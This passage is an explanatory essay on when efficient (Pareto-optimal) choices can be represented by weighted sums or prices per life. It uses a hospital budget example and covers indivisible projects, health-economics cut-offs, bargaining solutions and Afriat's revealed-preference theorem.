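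The plan that saves 100 children and 20 old people is Pareto-optimal, because any plan that saves more old people saves fewer children. Suppose an old person counts for a tenth of a child. Saving five more old people then gains the equivalent of half a child and loses a quarter of a child, so Robert should change his plan. He should also change it if an old person counts for only a hundredth of a child, although the best change is then much smaller. For any positive weight, a small enough shift towards the old people gains more than it loses, so the original plan is best only if old people count for nothing.

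A zero weight has the opposite fault, since it also fits some wasteful plans. If Robert saves the 100 children and leaves the old people's ward empty, he lets 20 people die and no one else benefits. His score is the same as if he had saved them, because his scoring rule ignores old people.

*“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) begins with a picture of this shape. Economists had known for decades that allowing zero weights admits some plans that waste lives, while requiring positive weights excludes some Pareto-optimal plans. In 1953 Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome is a limit of outcomes that are best under positive weights. In Robert's case, as the weight on old people shrinks towards zero, the best plan approaches 100 children and 20 old people. With three or more groups,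 however, such a limit can be a plan that wastes lives.

Che and colleagues close the gap by choosing in rounds. Each round has its own weights and keeps only the remaining plans with the highest score. Early rounds may give some groups no weight, but each new round gives weight to every group that already had it and to at least one more, until all groups have some. They prove that an outcome in a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal if and only if some sequence of rounds selects it. In the example, the first round counts only children and keeps every plan that saves all 100. The next round also gives old people some weight, and the best remaining plan saves 20 of them.

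They compare this to serial dictatorship, a procedure already used to allocate school places and human organs, in which people take turns choosing from what earlier choosers have left. They also show that a single round is enough if the weights can be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An administrator can therefore avoid waste even if he gives children absolute priority and uses old people's lives only to break ties, although no ordinary weights can express those values.

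His ranking lacks continuity, the property that a very small change in the outcomes never reverses a strict ranking. He ranks 100 children and 20 old people above 100 children and 10 old people, but if the first plan saved even a millionth of a child fewer, he would rank it lower. Rankings based on ordinary positive weights are always continuous. Che and colleagues show that his ranking still has a weaker kind of continuity, because it stays the same when only the number of old people changes slightly.

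Robert can ignore these complications if he has a finite list of divisible projects. Proposition 6 of the *Supplement to “‘Near’ Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima”* (2024) implies that a plan is then Pareto-optimal if and only if it is best under some set of strictly positive weights. With such a list, the attainable region has finitely many flat sides, so one is the steepest. Along the steepest side in the three-project example, saving one more child means saving six fewer old people. Counting an old person as a tenth of a child therefore justifies the plan that saves no old people, so the weight needn't be zero. Zero weights become necessary only when the edge curves, as it did when each extra old person cost more to save than the last.

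### The theorem's relatives

The same theorem appears in several fields under different names. In discussions of rationality it is called the fungibility theorem, after Stiennon's LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, which credits an earlier statement to Stuart Armstrong. The post replaces the hospital with a person who cares about several things, such as the welfare of her family, the welfare of all mammals and the survival of civilisation, and can measure each with a number. She chooses a policy for the rest of her life. She can toss a coin today to decide between any two policies, and she judges each policy by the average results she expects, so her options form a convex set. If no set of weights makes her policy the best, another policy would give her more of something she values and no less of the rest.

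Stiennon offers this as an improvement on the best-known argument for maximising expected utility, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising the average value of a utility function. Their theorem gives no guidance to a person whose preferences violate the axioms, because maximising any utility function will sometimes mean doing something she doesn't want to do. The fungibility theorem instead appeals directly to what she already cares about.

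A commenter on the post illustrates it with two people who share the cost of a raffle ticket. They can choose from three tickets, each with different chances of winning the same three prizes. One person scores the tickets at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.64, and the other at 1.30, 1.24 and 1.86. Both prefer the third ticket to the first, so no positive weights on their scores would lead them to buy the first. They could buy either of the others, depending on the weights, but they would buy the second only if each of the first person's points counted for more than 31 of the second person's. As the commenter says, the theorem can't be used to choose the weights, except that they shouldn't be negative.

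The example also shows why weights are easier to interpret in a hospital. If the first person multiplied all her scores by ten, her preferences would be the same, but the weight on her points would have to be a tenth as large to give the same result. A life is a natural unit, so we know what it means to give one child as much weight as five old people.

Economists use the same geometry to prove the second welfare theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, any Pareto-optimal way of dividing goods among people can arise from a competitive market if people start with suitable holdings. We draw a hyperplane between the available bundles of goods and the bundles that would make people better off, and its slope gives the market prices. The main difference is that the axes show amounts of each good rather than how well each group does. Stiennon calls it virtually the same theorem with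 a different interpretation. The *Supplement* by Che and colleagues uses their method to prove a version that doesn't require everybody to start with some of every good, an assumption few real economies would meet.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 reaches a similar conclusion from different premises. Harsanyi assumed that each person in a group has preferences satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that a planner choosing on the group's behalf does too, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus perhaps a constant. The indifference condition implies that the planner's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities. Under the axioms, a fifty-fifty gamble has a utility halfway between those of its two results, for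 the planner as well as for each individual. The function relating the planner's utility to the individuals' utilities must preserve such averages for gambles at any odds, so it has to be a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant. If the planner also prefers any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the weights are positive.

Harsanyi assumes that the planner already has a utility function and derives its form. The theorem about Robert starts from a single Pareto-optimal plan, without assuming that he has a utility function, and shows that some weights fit that plan. It doesn't show that the same weights will fit next year's plan, when he has a different budget and list of projects. He might save 35 children and 30 old people this year, which implies that a child counts for at least two old people, and then choose a plan next year that fits only if a child counts for one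 old person. Each plan could be efficient by itself, but Harsanyi's planner couldn't choose both, because a single utility function governs all of that planner's choices.

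## What if projects cannot be divided?

Hospitals often have to fund a project in full or not at all. Suppose Robert has $10 million, wants only to save as many lives as possible, and must choose from three such projects.

| Project | Cost ($ millions) | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | about $857,000 |
| B | 5 | 5 | $1,000,000 |
| C | 5 | 5 | $1,000,000 |

Project A saves the most people per dollar, but funding it leaves Robert only $4 million, which is too little for B or C, so he saves seven people. If he funds B and C instead, he spends the whole budget and saves ten, more than any other affordable plan would. Yet no single price per life is consistent with this plan, because funding B and C implies a price of at least $1,000,000 and rejecting A implies a price of at most about $857,000. The two decisions conflict in the same way as buying Johnny's transplant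 and refusing the dialysis machine, but this time Robert could not have saved more people with the same budget.

If Robert funds only A, all three of his decisions are consistent with any price between $857,000 and $1,000,000. But this plan is worse, because three people die whom he could have saved.

The proof for divisible projects relied on moving a dollar to wherever it saved more lives. When projects cannot be divided, a dollar taken from B does nothing for A. Cancelling B frees only $5 million, and A costs $6 million. Robert would have to cancel C as well, losing ten lives to save seven. If he could divide the projects, he would fund A and four fifths of B, saving 11 people, and his price would be $1,000,000 per life.

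The comparison between the transplant and the dialysis machine still holds, because the machine is cheaper and cancelling the transplant would free enough money to buy the whole machine. More generally, if Robert funds one project and refuses another that costs no more and saves more people, he is wasting lives whether or not he can divide the projects. This reasoning doesn't cover cases where the project with the better ratio is also more expensive.

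Whether a price fits depends on where the budget happens to run out.

| Budget ($ millions) | Best plan | Lives saved | Most lives if projects were divisible | Prices per life that fit the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | B or C | 5 | 5.8 | None |
| 6 | A | 7 | 7 | $857,000 to $1,000,000 |
| 10 | B and C | 10 | 11 | None |
| 11 | A and either B or C | 12 | 12 | $1,000,000 |
| 16 | A, B and C | 17 | 17 | $1,000,000 or more |

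As his budget grows, Robert drops B for A, then A for B and C, and then takes A back. Paulden (2016), in *Opportunity cost and social values in health care resource allocation*, gives an even more erratic case. He measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs (one QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent). Four treatments cost $3 million, $7 million, $6 million and $3.9 million, and provide 120, 260, 200 and 130 QALYs. With $6.8 million, the best plan is to fund only the $6 million treatment, for 200 QALYs. With $6.9 million, it is to fund the two cheapest treatments, for 250, and with $7 million, only the most expensive, for 260. With each extra $100,000, the health system replaces everything it was funding. The first $100,000 buys 50 QALYs at $2,000 each and the second buys ten at $10,000 each, although none of the treatments costs less than $25,000 per QALY.

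### Yudkowsky's caveats

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* already addresses some of this. Yudkowsky imagines an option that saves a hundred thousand lives for $200 million. It is a bargain at $2,000 per life, but Robert has only $100 million and must refuse it. Yudkowsky therefore limits his claim to options that are "small enough or granular enough". He then supposes that Robert has $4 million left after taking his other best opportunities. Robert cannot afford an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he takes one that saves eight for $4 million. Yudkowsky thinks part of the conclusion still holds, because Robert buys all the best options he can afford at his price.

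The condition about size covers projects A, B and C, since A takes three fifths of the budget and can't be split, but the statement about buying the best options doesn't cover them. A has the lowest cost per life and Robert can easily afford it, but he saves the most lives by leaving it out.

Even the $4 million example may not describe the best plan. Suppose that one of the projects Robert has already funded saves five people for $1 million. If he cancels it, he has $5 million and can save 15 people instead of eight. He gains seven lives and loses five, although the cancelled project was better value than either alternative. He should make a change like this whenever he can free up $1 million by giving up fewer than seven lives. Buying the best options first and spending what is left on whatever fits is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't always save the most people.

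The claim is still true on a looser reading. Suppose that Robert valued each life at $1.5 million and liked to keep unspent money, but could never spend more than $10 million. Funding B and C would be worth $15 million to him and cost $10 million, a surplus of $5 million. Funding A would give him a surplus of $4.5 million. He would choose B and C, so his behaviour matches that of someone with a consistent value for a life and a hard limit on spending. But we could do the same for the best plan on any list by setting the value of a life high enough. On this reading, the claim only repeats the assumption that Robert saves as many people as he can, and no longer gives a cut-off that separates the projects he funds from those he rejects.

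### Plans that no weights fit

The second form of the claim, about relative values, fails in a similar way. Suppose Robert can afford only one of three programmes and must fund it in full. The first saves ten children and no old people, the second saves ten old people and no children, and the third saves four of each. The third is Pareto-optimal, because each of the others saves fewer people in one of the groups.

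No weights make the third programme the best plan. If a child has weight w₁ and an old person w₂, it scores 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two scores ten times the larger weight, which is at least 5(w₁ + w₂). Robert's choice also implies two conflicting valuations. He gives up six children for four old people when he chooses the third programme over the first, so an old person must count for at least one and a half children. He gives up six old people for four children when he chooses it over the second, so a child must count for at least one and a half old people.

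The theorem about weights requires a convex set of outcomes, and this set isn't convex because Robert can't buy half a programme. If he could, an even mix of the first two programmes would save five from each group and beat the third. If the third had saved six from each group, equal weights would have made it the best choice.

Robert needn't be confused about what he wants. An administrator who cares most about whichever group fares worse would pick the third programme. That choice maximises the smaller of the two numbers saved, which is a utility function but not a weighted sum.

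A Pareto-optimal plan is unsupported if no set of weights makes it best. The term comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several competing goals, where writers have used it inconsistently. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish supported plans, which are best under strictly positive weights, from weakly supported ones, which are best under weights that may include zeros. An unsupported plan is neither. With a finite list of divisible projects, every Pareto-optimal plan is supported, so Robert can face unsupported plans only when he can't divide his projects.

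With whole projects, he faces a knapsack problem, in which someone packs items of different sizes and values into a limited space. Here each item has two values, one for each group of patients. In problems like this, unsupported plans typically outnumber supported ones, according to Könen and Stiglmayr, and *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) notes that the number of unsupported plans may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. So if we picked a Pareto-optimal plan at random, we should usually expect no weights to fit it exactly.

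The theorem is more useful than that suggests. Sayın (2024), in *Supported nondominated points as a representation of the nondominated set*, generated knapsack problems and assignment problems, such as matching workers to tasks, in several ways. Supported plans were outnumbered by unsupported ones, but they almost always represented the whole set of efficient plans well.

Both findings make sense if most unsupported plans are close to supported ones. *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Mota, Paquete and Vanderpooten, 2025) studies a method that first finds the supported plans by varying the weights. The method then searches for the other plans in triangles on the chart, each with neighbouring supported plans at two of its corners. Robert's example has one large triangle, between the plan that saves ten children and the plan that saves ten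 old people, so the plan that saves four of each can be far from any supported plan. On a long list of small projects, neighbouring supported plans usually save almost the same numbers of people, so the triangles are small and a plan inside one has nearly the same results as a supported plan.

### Three repairs

Weinstein and Zeckhauser mention three ways to justify treating goods as divisible when two people share them. The goods may really be divisible. There may be so many of them that each is small compared with the whole. Or the two people may accept lotteries, and value a chance of a good in proportion to its probability.

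A hospital could divide many health programmes by offering them to only some of the patients who need them, but people may object. Sendi's *Decision rules and uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (2005) describes a survey by Peter Ubel and colleagues about screening a population for colon cancer with a budget of $200,000. One test would cost $200,000 for everyone and prevent 1,000 deaths. A better test would cost $400,000 for everyone and prevent 2,200 deaths, so the budget would cover half the population and 1,100 deaths would be prevented. In the survey, 56 per cent of prospective jurors, 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making chose the worse test for everyone. Those who did were willing to let 100 more people die to treat everyone alike. An administrator who agrees with them has a goal besides saving lives,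 so both divisibility and the argument's assumption about his goals fail.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser give no reason for ruling out lotteries when an agency chooses public projects, but Robert's three projects suggest one. To imitate the best divisible plan, he would fund A and hold a lottery that gives B a four-fifths chance of being funded. On average he would spend $10 million and save 11 people. But he would actually spend $6 million without B or $11 million with it, and he doesn't have $11 million. This problem doesn't arise when two people draw lots for a good, because the good goes to whoever wins. If Robert draws lots only between plans he can afford, he can't save more than ten people on average, because none of those plans saves more than ten.

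Lotteries are more useful when there are two groups. Robert can toss a coin between the programme for children and the programme for old people without exceeding his budget, and on average he will save five people from each group. If he judges plans by the average numbers they save, the coin toss dominates the third programme, which saves four of each. Coin tosses fill the gap in his set of outcomes, which is how the fungibility theorem gets its convex set. But after the toss he will still have saved ten people from one group and none from the other. An administrator who chose the third programme to avoid that outcome has no reason to want the coin toss, whether or not it would be fair to the patients.

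Planning over several years can achieve what a lottery can't. Suppose Robert faces the same three projects every year and can carry money over. Over five years he has $50 million, which pays for A every year and B in four of them. He saves 55 people, or 11 a year, and his price is $1,000,000 per life. The projects are still indivisible, but each is now a much smaller part of the budget.

### The most a price can cost

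If there are many small projects, following a price can't do much harm, and we can calculate a limit. Suppose that a single price, 1/λ, fits Robert's plan, but he has an amount U left over because nothing else that meets the price is affordable. Let L be the number of lives he saves and L* the most he could have saved with the same budget. Then

L* − L ≤ λU.

The proof is the same as the one from a price to a best plan, except that it doesn't assume Robert spends his whole budget. His plan already has the highest possible total net value, so another plan can save more lives only by spending more money. It can spend at most U more, and each extra dollar adds at most λ lives.

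If Robert funds only project A, he leaves $4 million unspent. A price of $1,000,000 per life is consistent with this choice, so λ is one life per million dollars, and he saves at most four fewer lives than he could have. The actual shortfall is three lives.

Suppose he works down his list in order of lives per dollar and stops at the first project he can't afford, taking its ratio as λ. His leftover money is less than that project's cost, so he loses fewer lives than that project would have saved, however long the list is. Every dollar he spent saved at least λ lives, so the share of lives he loses is also no larger than the share of the budget he leaves unspent. With $100 million and no project above $1 million, he loses less than one per cent. In Yudkowsky's 2016 version of the example, where the transplant takes up most of the budget, the same calculation gives an upper limit of five sixths.

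This also gives an approximate form of the original claim. The best plan of whole projects may include some that fail the price test and leave out others that pass it, and each exception loses some net value. The total loss can't exceed λU, where U is the money that the price-following plan would leave unspent. If the price is $500,000 per life and no project costs more than $1 million, that is less than two lives. Buying Johnny's transplant and refusing the dialysis machine loses 3.8 lives at that price, so no best plan could include both decisions. Robert can still make exceptions for small projects or those close to the cut-off, because they lose less net value.

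In practice the loss is often smaller than the limit. In 1980, Egon Balas and Eitan Zemel noticed that the best solutions to random knapsack problems came very close to the best solutions with divisible items, as Lust and Teghem (2010) recall in *The multiobjective multidimensional knapsack problem*. The fastest methods for knapsack problems with a single goal use this by accepting everything well above the cut-off, rejecting everything well below it, and searching only among the items in between.

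### When size changes the cost per life

The proof for divisible projects also assumed constant returns to scale, meaning that half the money always buys half the benefit. Elbasha and Messonnier (2004) argue in *Cost‐effectiveness analysis and health care resource allocation* that real health programmes often break this assumption, and show that decision rules based on cost-effectiveness ratios are then not optimal. How much this matters for Robert depends on whether the cost per life rises or falls as a programme grows.

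If each additional QALY costs more as a project expands, perhaps because a clinic treats the easiest patients first, the argument still holds, but it must use the cost per additional QALY instead of the average cost. Paulden compares two treatments that a health system has partly funded. The first has received $5 million and produced about 126 QALYs, at an average of about $39,700 each. The second has received $6 million and produced about 173, at an average of about $34,600. Another $100,000 should go to the first treatment, where it would buy 1.67 QALYs, compared with 1.44 from the second. The second has a lower average cost, but its returns diminish faster.

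Under a best plan, saving one more life must therefore cost the same in every project that Robert could either expand or shrink. This marginal cost is his price. He may now have good reason to fund dozens of projects in part. The set of outcomes is still convex, because a project funded halfway between two levels saves at least as many lives as the average of the numbers it saves at those levels.

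If a project's cost per life falls as it grows, there may be no price per life that matches the best way to spend the budget. Sendi gives the example of radiotherapy, which needs expensive equipment before it can help anyone. Suppose that the equipment costs $4 million, and that each life then costs $200,000, up to 20 lives. Robert has $7 million, and his only alternative is a drug that saves lives at $500,000 each. He should buy the equipment and save 15 people, because the drug would save only 14. But no price per life would lead him to choose 15. Treating all 20 patients would cost $8 million, or $400,000 per life. At any higher price he should treat all 20, at any lower price he shouldn't buy the equipment, and at exactly $400,000 treating all 20 or none would be better than treating 15. The limit on losses still holds but doesn't help, because at a price just below $400,000 he would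 fund nothing and leave the whole $7 million unspent.

Vaccination has a similar problem at the start, since a programme may have to reach a certain size before it protects unvaccinated people. Sendi suggests that programmes based only on prescription drugs may come closest to constant returns, although even drugs can become cheaper to make in bulk.

### Treatments that compete or interact

So far Robert has been able to fund any combination of projects he could afford. But often he has to choose one treatment for a disease and reject the rest. Suppose that one treatment would save eight patients for $2 million, another would save 11 patients from the same group for $5 million, and his price elsewhere is $500,000 per life. He should choose the first, even though the second costs about $455,000 per life, which is below his price. The second saves only three more people for an extra $3 million,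 and that money would save six people elsewhere.

For competing treatments, Robert therefore has to compare his price with the incremental ratio, which is the extra cost of moving to the next more effective treatment divided by the extra benefit. An observer who looked only at average costs would see him refuse to save some lives at $455,000 each but save others at $500,000 each, and would wrongly conclude that he was inconsistent.

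Even incremental ratios can depend on divisibility. In Ubel's survey, the cheaper cancer test prevents deaths at $200 each, and moving everyone to the better test would prevent another 1,200 deaths at about $167 each. The cheaper test is therefore worse than giving half the population the better one, so the usual method excludes it under a rule called extended dominance. This calculation assumes that the health system can treat any fraction of the population. Sendi shows that if we count patients as whole people, the best plan may give a few of them a treatment that extended dominance would rule out. For example, the leftover money may cover the cheaper treatment for one more patient but not the better one.

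Projects for different purposes can interact too. Suppose that staff training and coated catheters each cost $1 million. The training alone would prevent ten deaths from infection, the catheters alone would prevent nine, and the two together would prevent 11. On their own, the catheters cost about $111,000 per life saved. Once the staff are trained, however, the catheters save only one more person, so Robert should refuse them if his limit is $500,000 per life.

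Robert can deal with this by listing training, catheters and both together as three competing options, which makes the incremental ratios correct again. This is easy with only a few interactions, but ten projects that all affect one another have 1,024 possible combinations. Combining projects also creates larger indivisible ones. If a new operating theatre and a new surgical team each save nobody without the other, he has to treat them as one expensive project, and he may leave more money unspent if he can't afford it.

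### Are cut-offs good enough?

The health economists Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni began a long dispute about these assumptions in 1992 with *Cost effectiveness/utility analyses*, which argued that economists had paid little attention to the theory behind their decision rules. As Sendi explains, they thought real programmes were unlikely to be divisible or have constant returns. They recommended integer programming, which compares combinations of whole programmes, instead of ranking by ratio. They also objected to fixed cut-offs, because if a health system funds every new treatment that costs less than a set amount per QALY, and never lowers that amount when better treatments arrive, its spending will keep rising.

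Integer programming needs the costs and benefits of every programme, which few health systems have, so Birch and Gafni proposed a simpler rule. To fund a new programme, a health system must find existing ones it can cancel that would free enough money and have smaller benefits. Every change then improves health without increasing the budget. But following the rule can fail to produce the best plan. Suppose Robert is funding A, and somebody proposes B. He has $4 million spare, so he can pay for B only by cancelling A, which would mean losing seven lives to save five. He refuses, and later refuses C for the same reason. He would find the best plan only if someone proposed B and C together.

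Magnus Johannesson and Milton Weinstein, who co-wrote the 1973 paper on critical ratios with another researcher, defended the standard method in 1993. According to the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Cost–effectiveness analysis* (2016), Birch and Gafni considered the method unreliable, while Johannesson and Weinstein considered it an acceptable approximation.

*Mathematical programming for the efficient allocation of health care resources* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1996) offered a way to check how good the approximation is. Its framework can treat some programmes as divisible and others as indivisible, and can include minimum programme sizes, returns that change with scale, and interactions between programmes. It can also include ethical rules, such as treating all patients with the same needs alike, and can be used to measure how much health is lost by following each rule.

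Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues (2005), in *Mathematical programming for the optimal allocation of health care resources*, applied this method to three programmes in Britain's National Health Service, with £180 million spread evenly over 15 years. Requiring the same treatment for everyone with type 1 diabetes, a large group, reduced the total benefit by 520 QALYs, because all of them then got a less effective treatment that only some would otherwise have had. The same requirement for lymphoma patients under 60, a small group, reduced it by 19 QALYs. Extending the requirement to every group did not raise the loss above 520 QALYs. Almost all of the loss came from one large programme, as we would expect from the calculation about unspent money.

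Comparing whole plans also takes a lot of computation. Lust and Teghem report that by 2009 a leading exact method could find all the Pareto-optimal plans for 700 random items with two goals in under two hours, but could handle only 110 items with three goals. Ranking the same items by ratio takes almost no time.

The case for a cut-off is therefore strongest where each decision is small. Paulden finds that a single cut-off is exactly right only if treatments are divisible with constant returns, one treatment is partly funded, and any new treatment is small enough that paying for it changes spending only on the partly funded one. A national health service that ranks thousands of independent treatments, none costing more than a thousandth of its budget, will lose less than a thousandth of the possible benefit by using a cut-off. A hospital deciding whether to build a new wing could lose far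 more, so it would do better to compare whole plans.

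## Why must the decisions be judged together?

Comparing whole plans requires deciding which decisions belong in one plan. The theorem about weights covers one choice from one set of attainable outcomes. If Robert chooses again next year, or if two department heads each spend part of his budget, the theorem applies to each choice separately, and the weights may differ between choices. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* avoids this problem by giving Robert a single budget and a single list. Its conclusion that inconsistent spending wastes lives follows only for decisions he could have rearranged together.

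### Equal numbers every year

Suppose Robert has $3 million a year for two years and can't carry money over. In year 1, each million saves either four children or two old people. In year 2, the price of a heart drug has fallen and a children's medicine has become scarce, so each million saves either two children or four old people. Robert doesn't want to favour either group, so his rule is to save as many children as old people each year.

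In year 1 he therefore spends $1 million on children and $2 million on old people, and saves four of each. In year 2 he reverses the split and again saves four of each.

Neither of Robert's choices is wasteful by itself, because in each year he can save more old people only by saving fewer children. But the two choices imply very different values. In year 1 he could have moved money in either direction, trading two children for one old person or the reverse, and he did neither. His plan therefore makes sense only if saving a child matters exactly half as much as saving an old person. By the same reasoning, his plan for year 2 makes sense only if saving a child matters exactly twice as much.

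Over the two years he could have done much better.

| Plan | Saved in year 1 | Saved in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers each year | 4 children, 4 old people | 4 children, 4 old people | 8 children, 8 old people |
| Children in year 1, old people in year 2 | 12 children | 12 old people | 12 children, 12 old people |

If Robert moves $1 million from old people to children in year 1, he gains four children and loses two old people. If he also moves $1 million the other way in year 2, he loses two children and gains four old people. The two moves together save two more people in each group, and he has enough money to make both of them twice. The better plan also treats the groups equally over the two years, so the eight extra deaths come from insisting on equality within each year. (Whether equality within a year matters in itself is a moral question that the arithmetic leaves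 open.)

Robert would have avoided the loss if he had used the same weights in both years. If he had valued a child anywhere between half and twice as much as an old person, he would have spent all of year 1's budget on children and all of year 2's on old people.

This works in general, as long as the weights are positive. Suppose Robert picks the plan with the highest score each year, using the same weights. The score of a two-year plan is the sum of its yearly scores, so no other pair of plans has a higher total, and his two-year plan is Pareto-optimal. The converse also holds if his projects are divisible. If his two-year plan is Pareto-optimal, some set of weights gives it the highest score. Each year's plan must also have the highest score for that year under those weights, because a higher-scoring plan in either year would raise the total.

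### Two departments

The same thing can happen within a single year. Suppose a hospital's surgical department can save four children or two old people with each million dollars, and its medical department can save two children or four old people. Each has a budget of $3 million, and Robert instructs both heads to save equal numbers from each age group. They comply, and the hospital saves eight children and eight old people when it could have saved 12 of each. Neither head can find the waste by examining her own department, because no rearrangement of her $3 million would save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other.

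Robert could draw up a joint plan from both departments' lists of projects, or he could get the same result by telling both heads to count a child and an old person equally. The surgeons will then spend all their money on children and the physicians all of theirs on old people, although neither department knows what the other can do. If he later decides that the hospital is saving too few old people, he can tell both heads to give old people more weight.

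A relative value doesn't always determine how a department should divide its budget. Suppose Robert wants to save 15 children and six old people, which he can do if the medical department spends half its budget on children. The only weights that fit this plan count one child as much as two old people. With those weights, every way of dividing the medical department's money gets the same score, so Robert also has to tell the department's head how much to spend on each group.

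Robert also needs a shared price, because shared weights don't determine how much money each department should have. The two hospitals with budgets of $40 million and $90 million, which chose from the same five projects, had prices of $400,000 and $1,000,000 per life. If a single authority funds both, it can move $10 million from the richer hospital to the poorer one, losing ten lives at the first and saving 25 at the second. Both hospitals then have a price of $500,000 per life, and moving more money would not increase the total number of lives saved. Each administrator was already saving as many people as her budget allowed, so the waste came entirely from how the authority had divided the money.

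Separate budgets can explain why two departments have different prices per life, but not why they place different relative values on children and old people, because each department could correct that difference with the money it already has.

### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments on Stiennon's *A fungibility theorem*, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the theorem doesn't give people a reason to maximise a weighted sum of the things they value. Dai thinks of a decision procedure as a rule that picks one outcome from any set of feasible outcomes. Such a rule can pick a Pareto-optimal outcome from every set and still need different weights for different sets, in which case no single weighted sum reproduces its choices. Another commenter made the same objection, noting that although every Pareto-optimal plan has weights that fit it, it doesn't follow that the same weights fit every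 plan the procedure picks.

Dai's examples come from bargaining theory, the study of how parties with conflicting interests might reach an agreement, given what each would get without one. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over this fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

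Suppose one representative bargains for the children and another for the old people, and Robert can't spend anything if they disagree. In the two-year example, both solutions divide each year's money equally, which saves six children and three old people in year 1, and three children and six old people in year 2. The implied value of a child is again half an old person in one year and two old people in the next. The total is nine from each group, which is better than Robert's eight. But if the representatives had bargained once over both years, both solutions would have saved 12 from each group.

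The implied weights can also change when somebody's fallback changes. In the raffle example, the two buyers scored the second ticket at 0.66 and 1.24 and the third at 0.64 and 1.86. The commenter who invented the example supposes that not buying a ticket is worth 0.635 to the first person and 1 to the other. The second ticket then gives them gains of 0.025 and 0.24, with a product of 0.006, and the third gives gains of 0.005 and 0.86, with a product of 0.0043. If they must choose one ticket outright, Nash's solution is the second, because the first person has little to lose by not buying. If not buying were worth only 0.5 to her, and both people's scores for the tickets stayed the same, the product for the third ticket would be more than three times as large as for the second, and Nash's solution would be the third.

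Stiennon replied that we should judge the procedure as a whole rather than each choice separately. Before Robert knows which problem he will face, he can give each possible problem a probability (called a prior) and calculate how many people in each group a procedure would save on average. Suppose he will face only one year, equally likely to have year 1's costs or year 2's. Bargaining after he learns the costs saves an average of 4.5 children and 4.5 old people, while counting everyone equally saves an average of six of each. Bargaining therefore does worse for both groups, even though it never leads to a wasteful choice on any single problem. Stiennon concluded that a Pareto-optimal combination of procedure and prior is equivalent to a set of weights. Someone who could decide today which rule to follow from now on would, in a sense, have no more decisions to make.

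Dai answered that the representatives could apply the bargaining solution to these averages before anyone knows the costs. The procedure would then be Pareto-optimal on Stiennon's terms too, but its weights would depend on how probable each year's costs are thought to be. Nash's solution implies that a child counts for half an old person if year 1's costs have a probability of 90 per cent, and for two old people if they have a probability of 10 per cent. So a single set of weights still can't replace the procedure.

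Robert may have only one prior, in which case it might not matter that another would have given him different weights. Dai cares because a procedure can avoid waste without working by maximisation, so wanting to avoid waste is no reason to adopt maximisation as a method. He imagines two people who want an AI to make their joint choice. They could find all the Pareto-optimal outcomes, pick one by bargaining, work out the weights that fit it, and program the AI to maximise a sum with those weights. The AI would then recompute the outcome they had already chosen, so they could just as well have programmed it to apply the bargaining solution directly.

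Stiennon came to agree that part of the dispute was about method. A policy can maximise a weighted sum even if the person who follows it never calculates one. He also added a note to his post conceding that it's unclear whether to judge a policy by one's present beliefs or by earlier ones, and the two can give different answers.

Weights are still useful when one person has to pass values on to others, as when Robert sends them to two departments that can't see each other's lists. They also prevent the loss Stiennon describes, which arises whenever problems that Robert could have planned for together have conflicting implied weights.

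### Afriat's theorem

Economists have another test of consistency, and the equal-numbers rule gets a different result on it. In revealed preference theory, an observer infers what a shopper prefers from what she buys. If she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have cost less, she reveals that she likes the first strictly more, because she could have bought the other and had money left for something extra.

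The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles in these comparisons. A shopper violates it if their choices reveal each bundle in a chain to be at least as good as the next, and the last to be strictly better than the first.

Two purchases are enough for a violation. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a shopper buys one apple and two oranges for $5. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two apples and one orange, again for $5. Each week she could have bought the other week's bundle for $4, so her choices reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other. No utility function that ranks more fruit above less can fit both purchases. She also wasted money, because she could have bought the same three apples and three oranges for $8 instead of $10 by buying the bundles in the opposite order.

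The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all that consistency requires in this setting. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem for any finite record of prices and purchases. The record satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it, meaning that no bundle the shopper could have afforded scores higher than the one she bought. (A function is concave if a mixture of two bundles always scores at least the average of their scores.)

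It is easy to see why a shopper with such a function satisfies GARP. Her scores can't fall or stay level all the way along a chain and then be higher at the end than at the beginning. For the other direction, write pₜ · x for the cost of bundle x at the prices of week t, and xₜ for the bundle she bought that week. If the record satisfies GARP, we can find a score uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each week such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

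uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

Finding these numbers is a linear programme. We can then give any bundle x the score

U(x) = the smallest, over all weeks t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ).

Any bundle she could have afforded in week t costs no more than xₜ at that week's prices, so its score is at most uₜ. By the inequalities, xₜ itself scores exactly uₜ, so no bundle she could have afforded scores higher.

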